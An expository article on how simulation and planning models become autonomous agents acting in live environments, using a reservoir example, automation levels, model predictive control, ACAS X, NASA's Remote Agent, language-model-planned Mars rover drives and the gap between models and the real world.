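# From simulation and planning models to autonomous agents in live environments

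## The difference between a model that advises and an agent that acts

A simulation model is a set of equations or a computer program that calculates how a system would behave under given conditions. A planning model searches for the actions that best meet a stated goal, using predictions of what each action would do. Engineers, doctors and traffic managers use both, and usually a person reads the result and decides what to do. An autonomous agent repeatedly measures the state of a system, chooses an action and carries it out, without a person deciding on or executing each step. Examples include driverless cars and insulin pumps that set their own dose. Such machines often contain a simulation or planning model, but most of what makes them agents is outside that model.

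### A reservoir forecast, planned for and controlled

Imagine a reservoir that holds 100 million cubic metres of water when full and contains 80 million this morning. Forecasters expect a storm to bring in 10 million today, 20 million tomorrow and 9 million the day after. The operator normally lets out 4 million a day. A simulation model of this reservoir needs little more than one line of bookkeeping (leaving out evaporation and seepage):

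water tonight = water this morning + inflow − release

The model takes the present volume, the expected inflow and a proposed release schedule, and calculates the resulting volumes. Releasing the usual 4 million a day gives 86 million tonight and 102 million tomorrow night, which is more than the reservoir can hold. Releasing 12 million a day, the most the river below can carry without flooding, gives 78, 86 and 83 million on successive nights. The model is a tool for what-if questions. Someone has to propose each schedule, and the model does not rank them.

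A planning model uses the same bookkeeping, plus a goal and some limits. Suppose the water company wants to keep as much water as possible for the summer while releasing the same amount each day, at most 12 million, and never holding more than 95 million behind the dam. The storm adds 39 million to the 80 million already there, so at least 24 million must leave over the three days. The planner therefore outputs a release of 8 million a day, with volumes of 82, 94 and 95 million behind the dam. This is a list of actions, and nothing in the valley has changed yet.

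A plan covers the situation the planner expected, while a policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation. One policy for this dam would be to release each morning whatever would bring the reservoir to 90 million cubic metres by evening, but never less than 4 million or more than 12 million. Its inputs are the gauge reading and the day's inflow forecast, and its output is the amount to release. Over the same storm, the rule produces releases of 4, 12 and 12 million and leaves 91 million in the reservoir, so the company loses 4 million cubic metres that the plan would have saved. But the rule still produces a release amount if the storm is twice as large or never comes. Engineers call a policy a controller once it runs a machine.

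The agent in this example is a program that reads the gauge each morning, fetches the forecast, applies the policy and drives the motors of the gate. Because it takes a fresh reading each day, it can also correct for the previous day's errors, provided the reading arrives in time. The live environment is the dam, the river and the people downstream. The agent's actions have consequences there, and the gauge picks up only some of them. Nobody can reset the live environment after an overflow, whereas a modeller can change a number and run a simulation again.

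Control theorists have a compact notation for all this. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, describe the physical system by

dx/dt = f(x, u, w) and y = h(x, w)

Here x is the state of the system (at the dam, the volume of water), u is the control input (the gate opening), w is the outside disturbances (the rain), and y is the observation (the gauge reading). A simulation model is an approximation of f, and a policy is a rule that turns the available information into u. The reservoir has an agent only when the policy's u is applied to the real f.

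### What the person in the middle was doing

Suppose the planner's 8 million a day appears on a screen in front of a dam operator. This is an advisory system, which means it outputs a recommendation that a person must carry out. The operator does much more than her official job of opening the gate, and much of that work isn't in any description of the software.

A person advised by a model can check the gauge reading that went into the calculation. If it matches yesterday's to the last digit after a night of rain, the sensor is probably stuck, and she can send someone to look. An agent will keep using the same stale reading unless an engineer has added a check on the age and plausibility of every reading.

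The model also has no variables for some conditions that matter. Divers may be inspecting the outlet this week, or a landslide may have half blocked the valley upstream. She notices because she knows what a normal week looks like. Software needs a way to detect conditions its designers didn't prepare for, and something safe to do next. This is probably the hardest of her contributions to replace, since nobody can list every odd case beforehand.

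She also adapts the advice. Eight million a day is an average, and she opens the gate in steps over two hours so that anglers on the gravel banks, who are not represented in the planning model, see the water rising and leave. For an agent to do the same, someone must discover this habit and turn it into a limit on how fast the gate may move. She also judges when to act, and may wait until a tributary below the dam has passed its peak. An automatic system needs explicit rules for when to compute, how long a result stays valid and when to leave the gate alone.

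Finally, she signs the log and answers for what happened. The substitute for this is mostly organisational. A named person or company accepts responsibility, and records let others reconstruct each action. People remain responsible even when the machine does the work. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described the jobs that automation had created over the previous 15 years as combining "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do", a combination that produces its own human errors.

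An advisory system's track record also reflects the judgment of the people who use it. If a planner has advised a dam's operator for ten years with good results, those results include the mornings when she ignored its recommendations. They don't show how well the planner would run the dam without her, because nobody has tried that.

### Levels of authority and the four functions

Between a recommendation on a screen and a gate that moves by itself there are several intermediate arrangements. The best-known list of them comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. It has ten levels:

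1. The person does the whole job up to the point of execution, which the computer takes over.
2. The computer works out the options.
3. The computer works out the options and suggests one, and the person is free to ignore it.
4. The computer settles on one action, and the person carries it out or does not.
5. The computer settles on an action and executes it once the person approves.
6. The computer settles on an action and announces it early enough for the person to stop it.
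7. The computer does everything and always reports afterwards.
8. The computer does everything and reports only on request.
9. The computer does everything and reports if its own program rates the matter worth reporting.
10. The computer also determines whether to do the job at all, and whether anyone hears of it.

Four coarser authority levels are enough for most purposes: a system may recommend (levels 2 to 4), act after approval (5), act under supervision (6 and 7) or act unsupervised (8 to 10). The step from 5 to 6 is easy to underrate. If the operator is away, the gate stays shut at level 5 but opens at level 6, even though the software may be identical and the screen may differ only in the label on one button.

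A weakness of the scale is that it treats a whole system as automated to one degree. The US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, *Automation* (2003), defines automation as a device or system accomplishing on its own a function that a human formerly carried out, so a description of automation has to specify the function. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each to a different degree, and four arrangements at the same dam show how much those degrees can differ.

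| Arrangement at the dam | Gathering | Analysing | Deciding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood forecast sent to the operator | Automatic | Automatic | Person | Person |
| Planner whose proposals need a signature | Automatic | Automatic | Shared | Automatic |
| Operator who reads a painted scale and presses a button | Person | Person | Person | Automatic |
| Float that lifts the gate as the water rises | Automatic | None | Fixed by the builder | Automatic |

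How sophisticated a system is does not determine how much authority it has to act. A flood forecasting system may use a supercomputer and still be unable to move a floodgate. A simple float can operate a gate day and night without supervision, even though it contains no model. Improving the forecast does not by itself give the forecasting system any more control over the gate.

Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automating one function changes the human work that remains. Researchers disagree about how well such schemes predict that work. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000, with some concern, that people had taken the ten levels more seriously than expected. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to Kaber, agree with him that the existing models of types and levels may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that this leaves a frustrating gap between prediction and observation.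 The levels and functions are therefore best used to describe who does what, since they are a poor basis for forecasting how well the arrangement will work.

Neither scheme covers a system's authority to change itself. Eslami and Yu use "autonomy" only for producing control inputs without outside intervention under a fixed rule, and "agency" for the authority to change that rule during operation. At the lowest of their five levels of agency, the policy is fixed. At successive levels above that, a system may adjust its own parameters, switch between strategies and tools, rearrange how its components connect and, at the top, revise its own goals. By their definition, the float at the dam is fully autonomous but has no agency. Engineers ordinarily use "agent" more loosely, for something that observes, chooses and acts repeatedly, and such an agent may well run on a fixed policy. The distinction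 is still useful because a dam owner who approves a controller has approved one particular rule, and if the controller can rewrite that rule, it is less clear what the owner has approved.

### Digital models, digital shadows and digital twins

Vendors sell many models of physical equipment as "digital twins". A common typology from Kritzinger and colleagues (2018), as explained in *Introduction to Digital Twins for the Smart Grid* (2026), sorts these models by how far data exchange and control are automatic. With a digital model, people enter the data by hand, and the model has no control over the physical system. With a digital shadow, data flow automatically from the physical system to the computer, but not back. With a digital twin, data flow automatically in both directions, so a change on the computer also changes the physical system. *Towards a Unifying Reference Model for Digital Twins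 of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) gives a computer-aided design drawing of a car as an example of a digital model, and the dashboard that displays the car's speed and mileage as an example of a shadow. At the reservoir, a spreadsheet that an engineer fills in would be a model, a display that follows the gauge would be a shadow, and a system that sends its computed gate setting straight to the motors would be a twin.

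Usage is looser than the typology. According to *Toward Reproducibility of Digital Twin Research* (2024), people often present a digital shadow as a digital twin. Some of the confusion goes back to early definitions. *Digital Twin* (Fuller, Fan and colleagues, 2019) quotes one that NASA published in 2012, which describes a simulation that uses sensor updates and fleet history to mirror the life of a flying vehicle but mentions no path back to the vehicle. *A Comprehensive Review of Digital Twin* (2022) even applies the term to the model of Apollo 13 on which engineers on the ground tested ways to rescue the crew, though the astronauts had to carry out whatever the engineers found. The same review adds that a twin used for control needs an automatic two-way flow. *Trans-Domain Digital Twin* (2026) defines the term more permissively, allowing the output to return as recommendations, corrections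 or control, and only where the infrastructure to execute it exists. The reservoir planner with its human operator could count as a twin under that definition.

A buyer therefore cannot tell from the name "digital twin" whether a product can act, and most cannot. IBM's *What is the digital twin maturity model?* lists five stages of digital twin, from a one-time 3D rendering to an autonomous system. According to IBM, every stage below the top one needs human operators to affect the physical system. Sometimes a twin's lack of control is deliberate. *Mathematical Modeling of a Cognitive Continuum Digital Shadow for Large-Scale, Cross-Facility Workflows* (2026) presents a twin for computing work spread over several facilities. It considers it highly unlikely, for cybersecurity reasons, that such a twin could control the system, so it proposes a digital shadow instead, though it still uses the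 word "twin". The security concern is reasonable, since any channel that lets a model control a system could also let an intruder control it.

Even a true twin in the Kritzinger sense need not be an agent, because the typology concerns the direction of data flow and leaves open who makes the decision. If an operator drags a slider on the digital dam and the real gate follows, the link is automatic both ways, but the operator makes the decision and controls the gate remotely through the twin.

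### Running a simulator and running a dam

An agent that operates a simulator and a simulator whose output operates a real system look alike in a demonstration, but they differ in almost everything that matters for safety. In the first arrangement, a program sets the inflows, starts a run, reads the result, changes the release schedule and tries again, with no person involved. Language-model agents that run engineering simulations work this way. Such a program is fully an agent, but its environment is software that it can restart at will. The second arrangement may not need a clever agent. An engineer could simulate a thousand storms, store the best gate setting for each water level in a table, and connect the table to the motors that move the gates.

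Eslami and Yu's notation separates advising from acting. They write z for the outputs of external tools, such as predictions and plans, and treat z as part of the information available to the controller, along with the observation y, the stored memory and any messages from people or other agents. Only the control input, u, enters the equation for the physical system. An agent that runs a simulator changes z, but this doesn't affect the physical state, x, until something turns z into u. When a person does that, the system is advisory, and a bad run produces a bad recommendation that the dam's operator may still catch.

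The separation between advising and acting is harder to see when one program does both. A dam agent might test a gate setting in a simulator twenty times before sending it to the real gate. Software engineers often give the simulator and the real equipment the same interface so that they can develop on one and deploy on the other. The command to open the gate to 40 per cent is then identical in both cases, and whether water leaves the reservoir depends on where the program sends it.

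## What a planner needs before it can run in real time

A planner that advises a dam's operator can take hours to produce an answer, and the operator can compensate for what it misses. If its output controls the gate motors directly, it has to keep producing answers on time from readings that are noisy and slightly out of date. Engineers therefore build the planner into a loop: measure, estimate the state, predict, choose an action, send the command, confirm that it took effect, and repeat. The planner handles only prediction and the choice of action, and the other steps can fail even when the plan is sound.

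### The execution loop, step by step

The loop begins with a measurement, which may be wrong, late or missing. Every reading needs a time stamp, because a program that receives only the figure 84 million cubic metres cannot determine whether the gauge showed it a minute ago or yesterday.

From the readings the software estimates the state. Wind may pile water up against the dam, so that the gauge reads 84 million when the previous day's calculation gave 82. A common method, the Kalman filter, moves the calculated value part of the way towards the reading:

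estimate = calculated value + K × (reading − calculated value)

K lies between 0 and 1 here, and it increases with the gauge's reliability relative to the model's. With K at 0.5, the estimate is 83 million. If K is too high, the gate moves with every gust of wind, and if it is too low, the gate responds late to a real flood.

The model then predicts the effect of each possible release. An error in its equations makes these predictions wrong even when the estimate is right. The predictions must also start from the moment the gate will move. If measuring, calculating and moving the gate take three hours in total, the software must first work out how much water will arrive in that time.

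A planner usually chooses an action by searching through many possible ones, and the time this takes varies. An optimiser that normally finishes in two seconds may need ten minutes during an unusual storm. A live planner therefore needs a deadline and a fallback action to send if it has no answer by then, such as the next action in its previous plan.

A command sent over the network can arrive late, twice or not at all. A program can safely repeat "open the gate to 40 per cent", but "open the gate a further 10 per cent" moves the gate twice if the network delivers it twice.

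An acknowledgement from the motor shows only that the command arrived, so the software has to read a position sensor on the gate to confirm that the gate moved. Confirmation matters just as much when a person carries out the command. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, it told one crew to climb and another to descend, but the pilot told to climb followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) states that the aircraft would not have collided if TCAS had detected this and reversed its advice to the other crew.

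Finally, the software needs a rule for when to plan again. If it waits too long, it acts on a plan for conditions that have passed. If it replans at every small change, it may alternate between two nearly equal plans and wear out the gate. While the planner is working, the system has to carry on with the old plan or wait in a safe state, if it has one.

### Model predictive control

The standard way to run a planner inside this loop is model predictive control. At every step, the controller solves a planning problem that covers the next N steps, which engineers call the horizon:

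choose u(0), u(1), …, u(N−1) to minimise the sum of the costs ℓ(x(i), u(i))

subject to x(i+1) = F(x(i), u(i), w(i)) and to the limits on x and u

Here x(0) is the latest estimate of the state, u(i) is the action planned for step i, w(i) is the forecast disturbance, and F is the model's prediction of the next state. The controller carries out only u(0), then takes a new measurement and solves the problem again with the horizon moved forward one step.

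The planner's equal daily release for the reservoir was 8 million cubic metres, which kept the volume within its limit of 95 million. Suppose the controller releases the first 8 million, but 12 million flows in that day instead of the expected 10. The reservoir then holds 84 million that night instead of 82. The forecast inflows for the next two days are still 20 and 9 million, and the new horizon adds a fourth day, also with 9 million. Releasing 8 million a day would bring the reservoir to 96 million the next night, over the limit. The new plan releases 9 million a day, which gives 95 million on all three nights. The controller releases 9 million the next day and then plans again.

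The controller calculates three days of releases, though it uses only the first, so that the first release doesn't leave it with no good options later. A controller that looked only one day ahead would release nothing on the first morning, because 80 million plus 10 million is still below the limit. The next day, even the maximum release of 12 million would leave 98 million behind the dam.

Sometimes no schedule can meet every limit. If the forecast for the second day doubles to 40 million, no permitted release can keep the reservoir below 95 million, and an optimiser with strict limits will return no answer when the dam's operators most need one. Designers often replace some of the limits with heavy penalties, so that the optimiser returns the schedule that exceeds them least. Someone has to decide in advance whether the schedule may cut into the safety margin at the dam or exceed the maximum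 release that protects the valley.

### A leak and an old reading

Taking a new measurement before each action also makes the controller tolerant of a slightly wrong model. Suppose the reservoir leaks 1 unit of water at every step, and the model doesn't include the leak. Let e(k) be the shortfall against the planned volume at step k, starting from zero. An open-loop controller carries out its schedule without looking at the gauge, so the shortfall grows by 1 each time:

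e(k+1) = e(k) + 1

After 50 steps the reservoir is 50 units below the plan. A closed-loop controller reads the gauge at every step and reduces the release by the whole shortfall. This leaves only the latest leakage, so the error is e(k+1) = e(k) − e(k) + 1 = 1 unit for as long as the leak lasts.

This result depends on a fresh reading. If the reading is d steps old, the controller corrects for a past shortfall:

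e(k+1) = e(k) − e(k−d) + 1

The table gives the shortfall over the first 12 steps. Negative numbers mean that the reservoir is above the planned volume.

| Reading used | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (open loop) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Current | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
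| One step old | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two steps old | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −3 | −2 | 1 | 5 | 8 |

With readings one step old, the shortfall moves between 0 and 2 for ever. With readings two steps old, the controller keeps holding back water to make up a shortfall that it has already made up, and then overcorrects in the other direction. Each swing is about three and a half times as large as the one before. By step 29 the reservoir is 57 units short, which is worse than the open-loop schedule after 50 steps. (A real gate would reach its fully open and fully closed positions long before that.)

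One remedy is to correct more gently. If the controller makes up only a quarter of the shortfall each time, the error with readings two steps old rises to about 4.6 and then settles at 4. A better remedy uses the controller's record of its own commands. To calculate the present volume, the controller adds the effect of the two corrections made since the old reading to that reading. This holds the shortfall at a steady 3 units, which is the leakage over three steps. If the controller also works out from the repeated mismatch that 1 unit is lost at every step, and adds this to the model, the shortfall falls to zero. But the calculation is only right if the earlier commands took effect, so a controller that compensates for delay depends heavily on the confirmation step.

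### When the agent also changes its own rules

An agent made of several programs has other sources of delay besides an old gauge reading. Eslami and Yu add up the time an agent takes to compute its action, update its parameters, call external tools, select a strategy, rearrange its components and revise its goals. They treat both the total delay and the changes themselves as reducing stability.

Their analysis uses a Lyapunov function, a number that is zero when the system is at its target and positive everywhere else. Under a good fixed controller with no delay, this number shrinks at some rate γ. Delay and changes to the controller reduce this rate. In the version that Eslami and Yu simulate, the remaining margin is

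λ = γ − Lρ − βτ − (ln ν)/T

Here ρ is how fast the agent changes its own parameters, τ is the total delay, T is the average time between controller switches, and L and β measure how sensitive the system is to parameter changes and delay. The number ν is the largest factor by which a switch can raise the Lyapunov function. Switching can destabilise a system even when every controller is stable alone, because each switch may undo some progress and the next may come before the system recovers. The full condition has further terms for revising goals and rearranging components. If λ is positive, the system is certain to settle.

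An agent that takes longer to compute must switch strategies less often to keep a guarantee of stability. In the paper's example, with no delay and no parameter changes, the theory requires an average of at least 1.3 seconds between switches. The simulated boundary was close to this (the paper gives both 1.2 and 1.35 seconds). By the formula, a delay of 0.1 seconds raises the requirement to 2.2 seconds, and a delay of 0.2 seconds raises it to 7.2. Above about 0.24 seconds of delay, the formula cannot guarantee stability at any switching rate.

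Eslami and Yu also simulated all three effects together. With slow parameter changes, a delay of 0.03 seconds and 4 seconds between switches, λ was 0.217 and the system settled. With fast changes, a delay of 0.2 seconds and 0.4 seconds between switches, λ was −4.662 and the system diverged. Two cases so far apart cannot establish their claim that the sign of λ is a reliable early indicator of instability. When λ is negative, stability is no longer guaranteed, but the system may still be stable.

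Still, the formula leads to useful design rules. Engineers can limit how fast an agent changes its parameters and leave a gap between the thresholds for switching. A dam might switch to its flood programme above 92 million cubic metres and return to normal only below 88 million, so that small waves around one threshold don't trigger repeated switches. When different programs control the delays, the switching and the parameter changes, none of them can check the total alone. Eslami and Yu acknowledge that the constants may be hard to establish for something as complex as a large language model, and without them nobody can calculate the margin.

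### Planning in advance: ACAS X

Another way to reduce delay is to plan before the system goes into operation. Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), the successor to TCAS, works this way. TCAS extends the paths of both aircraft in straight lines, assumes that the pilot will respond after five seconds, and applies a long list of rules. ACAS X replaces those rules with a table of solutions to a decision problem, computed in advance.

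The problem is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a cost for each move. A state describes the positions and speeds of the two aircraft, and an action is an instruction such as "climb". Near-collisions have a very large cost. Issuing an instruction has a small one, because pilots lose trust in a system that gives too many alarms. The cost of an action is:

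cost of an action = its immediate cost + the average of the lowest costs available in the possible next states, weighted by their probability

A computer starts at the moment of the potential collision, where the penalties are known, and works backwards one time step at a time. Kochenderfer and colleagues describe a prototype with up to 10 million states. The possible flight paths outnumbered the particles in the universe, but the backward calculation covered them all in about 10 minutes on a desktop computer. The table it produced took up about 300 megabytes.

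Once a second during flight, ACAS X takes sensor measurements, estimates how probable different states are, looks up the costs in the table and selects an instruction. It does no searching, so it always has an answer in time. Regulators can also certify one table for every manufacturer, and an update replaces the table without changing the program.

Each entry in the ACAS X table also accounts for later corrections, because it reflects the best response to every possible next state. Ordinary model predictive control instead makes an open-loop plan, a single sequence of actions, and relies on replanning when something unexpected happens. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that methods that account for later corrections do much better than open-loop plans when the future is very uncertain.

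However, a table can cover only a few variables. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) describes the version for unmanned aircraft, which has seven, including the distance to the other aircraft, the speeds of both and the previous instruction. With ten values for each variable, seven variables would make 10 million combinations and eight would make 100 million. The method is also approximate, because the offline calculation treats the state as known, whereas sensors measure it only roughly, as *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) explains.

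In an airliner, ACAS X advises the pilot, who changes the aircraft's vertical speed. This is level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) puts the typical warning at about 20 to 40 seconds before a potential collision. In unmanned aircraft, the system can also choose a weak or strong turn to either side. The table would be the same whether a remote pilot or an autopilot made the turn.

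### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

In May 1999, NASA tested the Remote Agent, a planning program that ran on board the probe Deep Space 1. Ground staff normally send a spacecraft a detailed list of commands with exact times, but the Remote Agent received goals, such as running the ion engine for at most 12 hours, and worked out the commands itself. Nobody could have stored a table of every situation the probe might encounter, so the program planned during the flight.

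*Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes the three main parts of Remote Agent. A planner turned goals into a schedule of tasks. An executive broke each task down into commands and sent them. A diagnosis program called Livingstone used a model of the spacecraft to predict what the sensors should show after each command, and inferred what had probably failed if the readings differed. If the camera didn't switch on, for example, Livingstone could recommend resetting it or repeating the command so that the plan could continue. If no repair worked, the executive discarded the plan, put the spacecraft on standby and requested a new plan.

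The planner took between 50 and 90 minutes to produce each plan on a 20-megahertz processor that the agent shared with the rest of the flight software. This was tolerable because the plans gave ranges of times and left some slack, so the executive could handle small delays and minor faults by itself and needed the planner only for serious failures.

Even so, the planner sometimes ran out of time in ground tests. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) attributes this partly to the team's own test cases, which assumed that the spacecraft could turn in 20 minutes at most, when real turns could take more than an hour. The team had also compressed a six-day test into two days, which removed most of the slack. After redesigning the two-day test, they tried 88 cases, concluded that the planner would still fail to finish at about 0.5 per cent of possible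 starting times, and prepared a procedure for when this happened.

The two-day run began on 17 May. Around seven the next morning, engineers noticed that the agent had failed to command the ion engine to stop. Two threads of the executive (parts of the program that run at the same time) were each waiting for a signal from the other. The programmers had left out a safeguard that prevents threads from interfering with each other, so the result depended on which thread reached a certain point first. The harmful order had never occurred in thousands of runs of the same code on the ground. The spacecraft was in no apparent danger, and the team ended the run with about 70 per cent of its objectives met.

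The team soon had a correction ready, but the mission's managers declined to send it because they thought it hadn't been tested enough. They instead approved a new six-hour run with the fault still in the software, since the fault was very unlikely to recur in so short a time. It didn't recur, but a message about the state of the ion engine was lost before it reached the agent, so the agent's estimate of that state no longer matched the real one. The mismatch was harmless, and the team completed its remaining objectives. Bernard and colleagues never found out why the message was lost, but they write that repeating such messages regularly would have avoided the problem.

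The experiment showed that a spacecraft could plan, act and replan without a person choosing each command. But it lasted less than two days in total, and the hardware faults the agent had to handle were simulated. The two unplanned faults were in the execution code and the transfer of measurements, and a better planner would not have prevented either.

### Two drives on Mars planned with a language model

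On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover followed routes on Mars planned by Claude, an Anthropic language model that can also interpret images. A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so nobody can steer the rover from Earth as it drives. Human planners normally choose a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, and send them to the rover together.

Claude chose the waypoints for these drives. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the rover for NASA, reports in *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) that the model used orbital images and data on the slope of the ground to identify bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, then produced a continuous path. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of driving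 the rover. Claude built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its work, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

JPL's engineers then ran the commands through the simulator they use for ordinary drives, checking more than 500,000 variables. They also reviewed the routes and made minor changes. Pictures taken from the ground, which Claude had not seen, gave a clearer view of sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor, so the drivers divided that part of the route more finely. After these checks, the team sent the commands to Mars, where the rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second.

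JPL's article says that the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners", but that describes the first draft more accurately than the route the rover received. In the terms used for the dam, the model had authority to act after approval. It planned each drive before the rover moved, and engineers on Earth had the last chance to change the plan.

The rover's software made the decisions that could not wait for a signal from Earth. Its navigation system, AutoNav, compares possible paths during the drive and steers around obstacles between the waypoints. It has only a view of the ground from the rover's height and cannot plan far ahead, so the rover still needs a route from Earth. The drives therefore combined a slow planning loop on Earth with a fast loop on Mars that already ran without people. Claude replaced part of the human work in the loop on Earth.

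According to Anthropic, the engineers estimate that using Claude this way will halve route-planning time. Neither organisation compares Claude's routes with human planners' routes over the same ground, and two successful drives are too few to show how often the model would make a serious mistake. Careful checking is very important on Mars, where the Spirit rover drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out.

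## Why a plan that is best in the model can fail in the world

A controller can plan on time, confirm every command and still do badly, because it chose the plan that did best in a model, and every model leaves out or misjudges something. The search for the best plan tends to favour plans that look better than they are because of these errors. In some systems, people also change their behaviour once a model starts to guide decisions, which can make a previously accurate model inaccurate.

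### The reality gap and the performance gap

Roboticists often meet this problem, because they commonly train robots in simulators before running them on real machines. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, distinguish two quantities. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated environment and the real one. It has two main parts, one for dynamics and one for perception:

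G_dyn = average of D(T_sim(s, a), T_real(s, a))

G_perc = average of D(O_sim(s), O_real(s))

Here T gives the probabilities of the next state after action a in state s, O gives the probabilities of the sensor readings in state s, and D is some measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. The averages are taken over the states and actions that occur in the real environment, so the size of the gap depends on which states the system reaches. If a reservoir model is wrong only about nearly full reservoirs, the gap is small while the operators keep the water low and larger under a policy that fills the reservoir to the limit.

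The performance gap is the difference between one policy's results in the two environments:

G_perf(π) = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

J(π) is the total reward that policy π can expect, with later rewards counting for less. Aljalbout and colleagues express the aim of moving from simulation to reality as minimizing the gap between J(π) in the simulator and J(π) in the real world. A robot that falls over at once in both environments would literally meet this aim, because its gap is about zero. The policy must therefore also do well in the simulator.

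The survey traces the reality gap to four parts of a robot system.

| Part | Typical simplification in a simulator | What happens on the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Rigid bodies, ideal joints, simple contact forces, no battery | Frames bend, joints have play, objects slip, and motors lose torque when the voltage drops |
| Sensing | Random noise of a fixed size, ideal depth measurements | Noise varies with distance, light and surface, and depth cameras lose data at the edges of objects |
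| Actuation | Motors that deliver the requested torque at once | Motors lag, and hidden filters and limits alter the commands |
| System design | Nearly perfect communication, no safety mechanisms | Messages arrive late or not at all, and safety mechanisms interrupt the motion |

Some of these errors occur when they do the most harm. For example, a battery's voltage drops most when the motors draw the most current, so the robot loses torque during its fastest movements. Other errors are hard to remove because the manufacturer restricts access to the firmware that contains the filters. Safety mechanisms can also widen the gap between model and world. Engineers might add a virtual wall that stops a robot arm near people, but the policy's training may not have included such stops.

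### How small errors build up

Suppose a model's prediction of a robot's position is wrong by 1 millimetre at every step, and the robot's own motion multiplies any error already present by a factor a:

next error = a × present error + 1

If a is 0.9, as for a ball near the bottom of a bowl, old errors fade and the total never exceeds 10 millimetres. If a is 1, as on a flat table, errors add up to 50 millimetres after 50 steps. If a is 1.1, as on top of a hill, they reach 1,164 millimetres after the same number of steps. But after one step the error is 1 millimetre in all three cases, so a test of one-step predictions cannot distinguish them.

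Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, measured this effect in a neural network that predicts the motion of a four-legged robot. Removing 30 per cent of the network's weights left it with 90 per cent of its predictive skill one step ahead, but only 39 per cent 100 steps (two seconds) ahead. In all ten recorded episodes, training the network on its own multi-step predictions gave better forecasts over 368 steps than training it on single steps. Single-step training gave better forecasts one step ahead, so anyone who checked only those would have chosen the method that was worse over 368 steps.

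For systems with an element of chance, the standard result is the simulation lemma. Kearns and Singh (a different Singh) proved the original version in 2002. They showed that if a model's rewards and transition probabilities are accurate enough, the value of every policy in the model is close to its true value. Their statement gives the required accuracy only up to an unspecified constant. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the usual modern form, for rewards between 0 and 1 at each step:

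value error ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ × ε_T / (2 × (1 − γ)²)

The discount γ weights a reward t steps ahead by γ to the power t. If each reward is at most 1, the highest possible total is 10 at a discount of 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. ε_R is the largest error in the expected reward. ε_T is the largest transition error, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between the true and modelled probabilities of all possible next states.

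If the rewards are exactly right and the transition error is 0.01, the formula allows a value error of up to 0.45 out of 10 at a discount of 0.9. With the same transition error, a discount of 0.99 allows an error of up to 49.5 out of 100, or almost half the value.

Such a large error can arise when a model leaves out a small chance of permanent failure. For example, a pump earns 1 per step while it runs. In the model it never breaks, but in reality it has a 0.5 per cent chance of breaking for good at each step. The transition error is 0.01, because the model puts 0.005 too much probability on "running" and 0.005 too little on "broken". The chance that the pump is still running after 100 steps is 0.995 to the power 100, or about 61 per cent. With a discount factor of 0.99, the pump is worth 100 in the model and 66.9 in reality.

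Lobel and Parr prove that this error of 33.1 is the largest possible for a system with these figures. At a discount of 0.9, the largest possible error is 0.43. The older formula gives 49.5 because it adds another 0.5 per cent of failures at every step without allowing for the pumps that have already failed.

The pump's model gives the correct reward for each state, so the whole error comes from the pump being in a different state from the one predicted. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) calls this state-displacement error, as opposed to response error, a wrong prediction of the reward in the state actually reached.

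These figures are all worst cases, because the pump loses everything when it fails, no controller can restart it, and the model's error is always in the same direction. In most systems, errors partly cancel and the controller can undo some of the damage. But the lemma covers policies that respond to every new measurement, so feedback alone does not remove the risk.

The policy that scores highest in the model can be worse in the world than the truly best policy by up to twice the bound on the model's error. The model's estimate may be too low for the best policy by the full bound and too high for the top-scoring one by the same amount.

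### Why searching for the best plan makes matters worse

When a planner chooses the plan with the highest estimated value, that estimate is too high on average, even if the estimates as a whole are right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest example, three options are all truly worth 0, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so the chosen option is worth 0.85 less than expected. With 10 such options, the highest estimate averages about 1.5, and with 1,000, about 3.2. Using a faster computer to compare more such options therefore raises the estimated value of the chosen one but not its true value.

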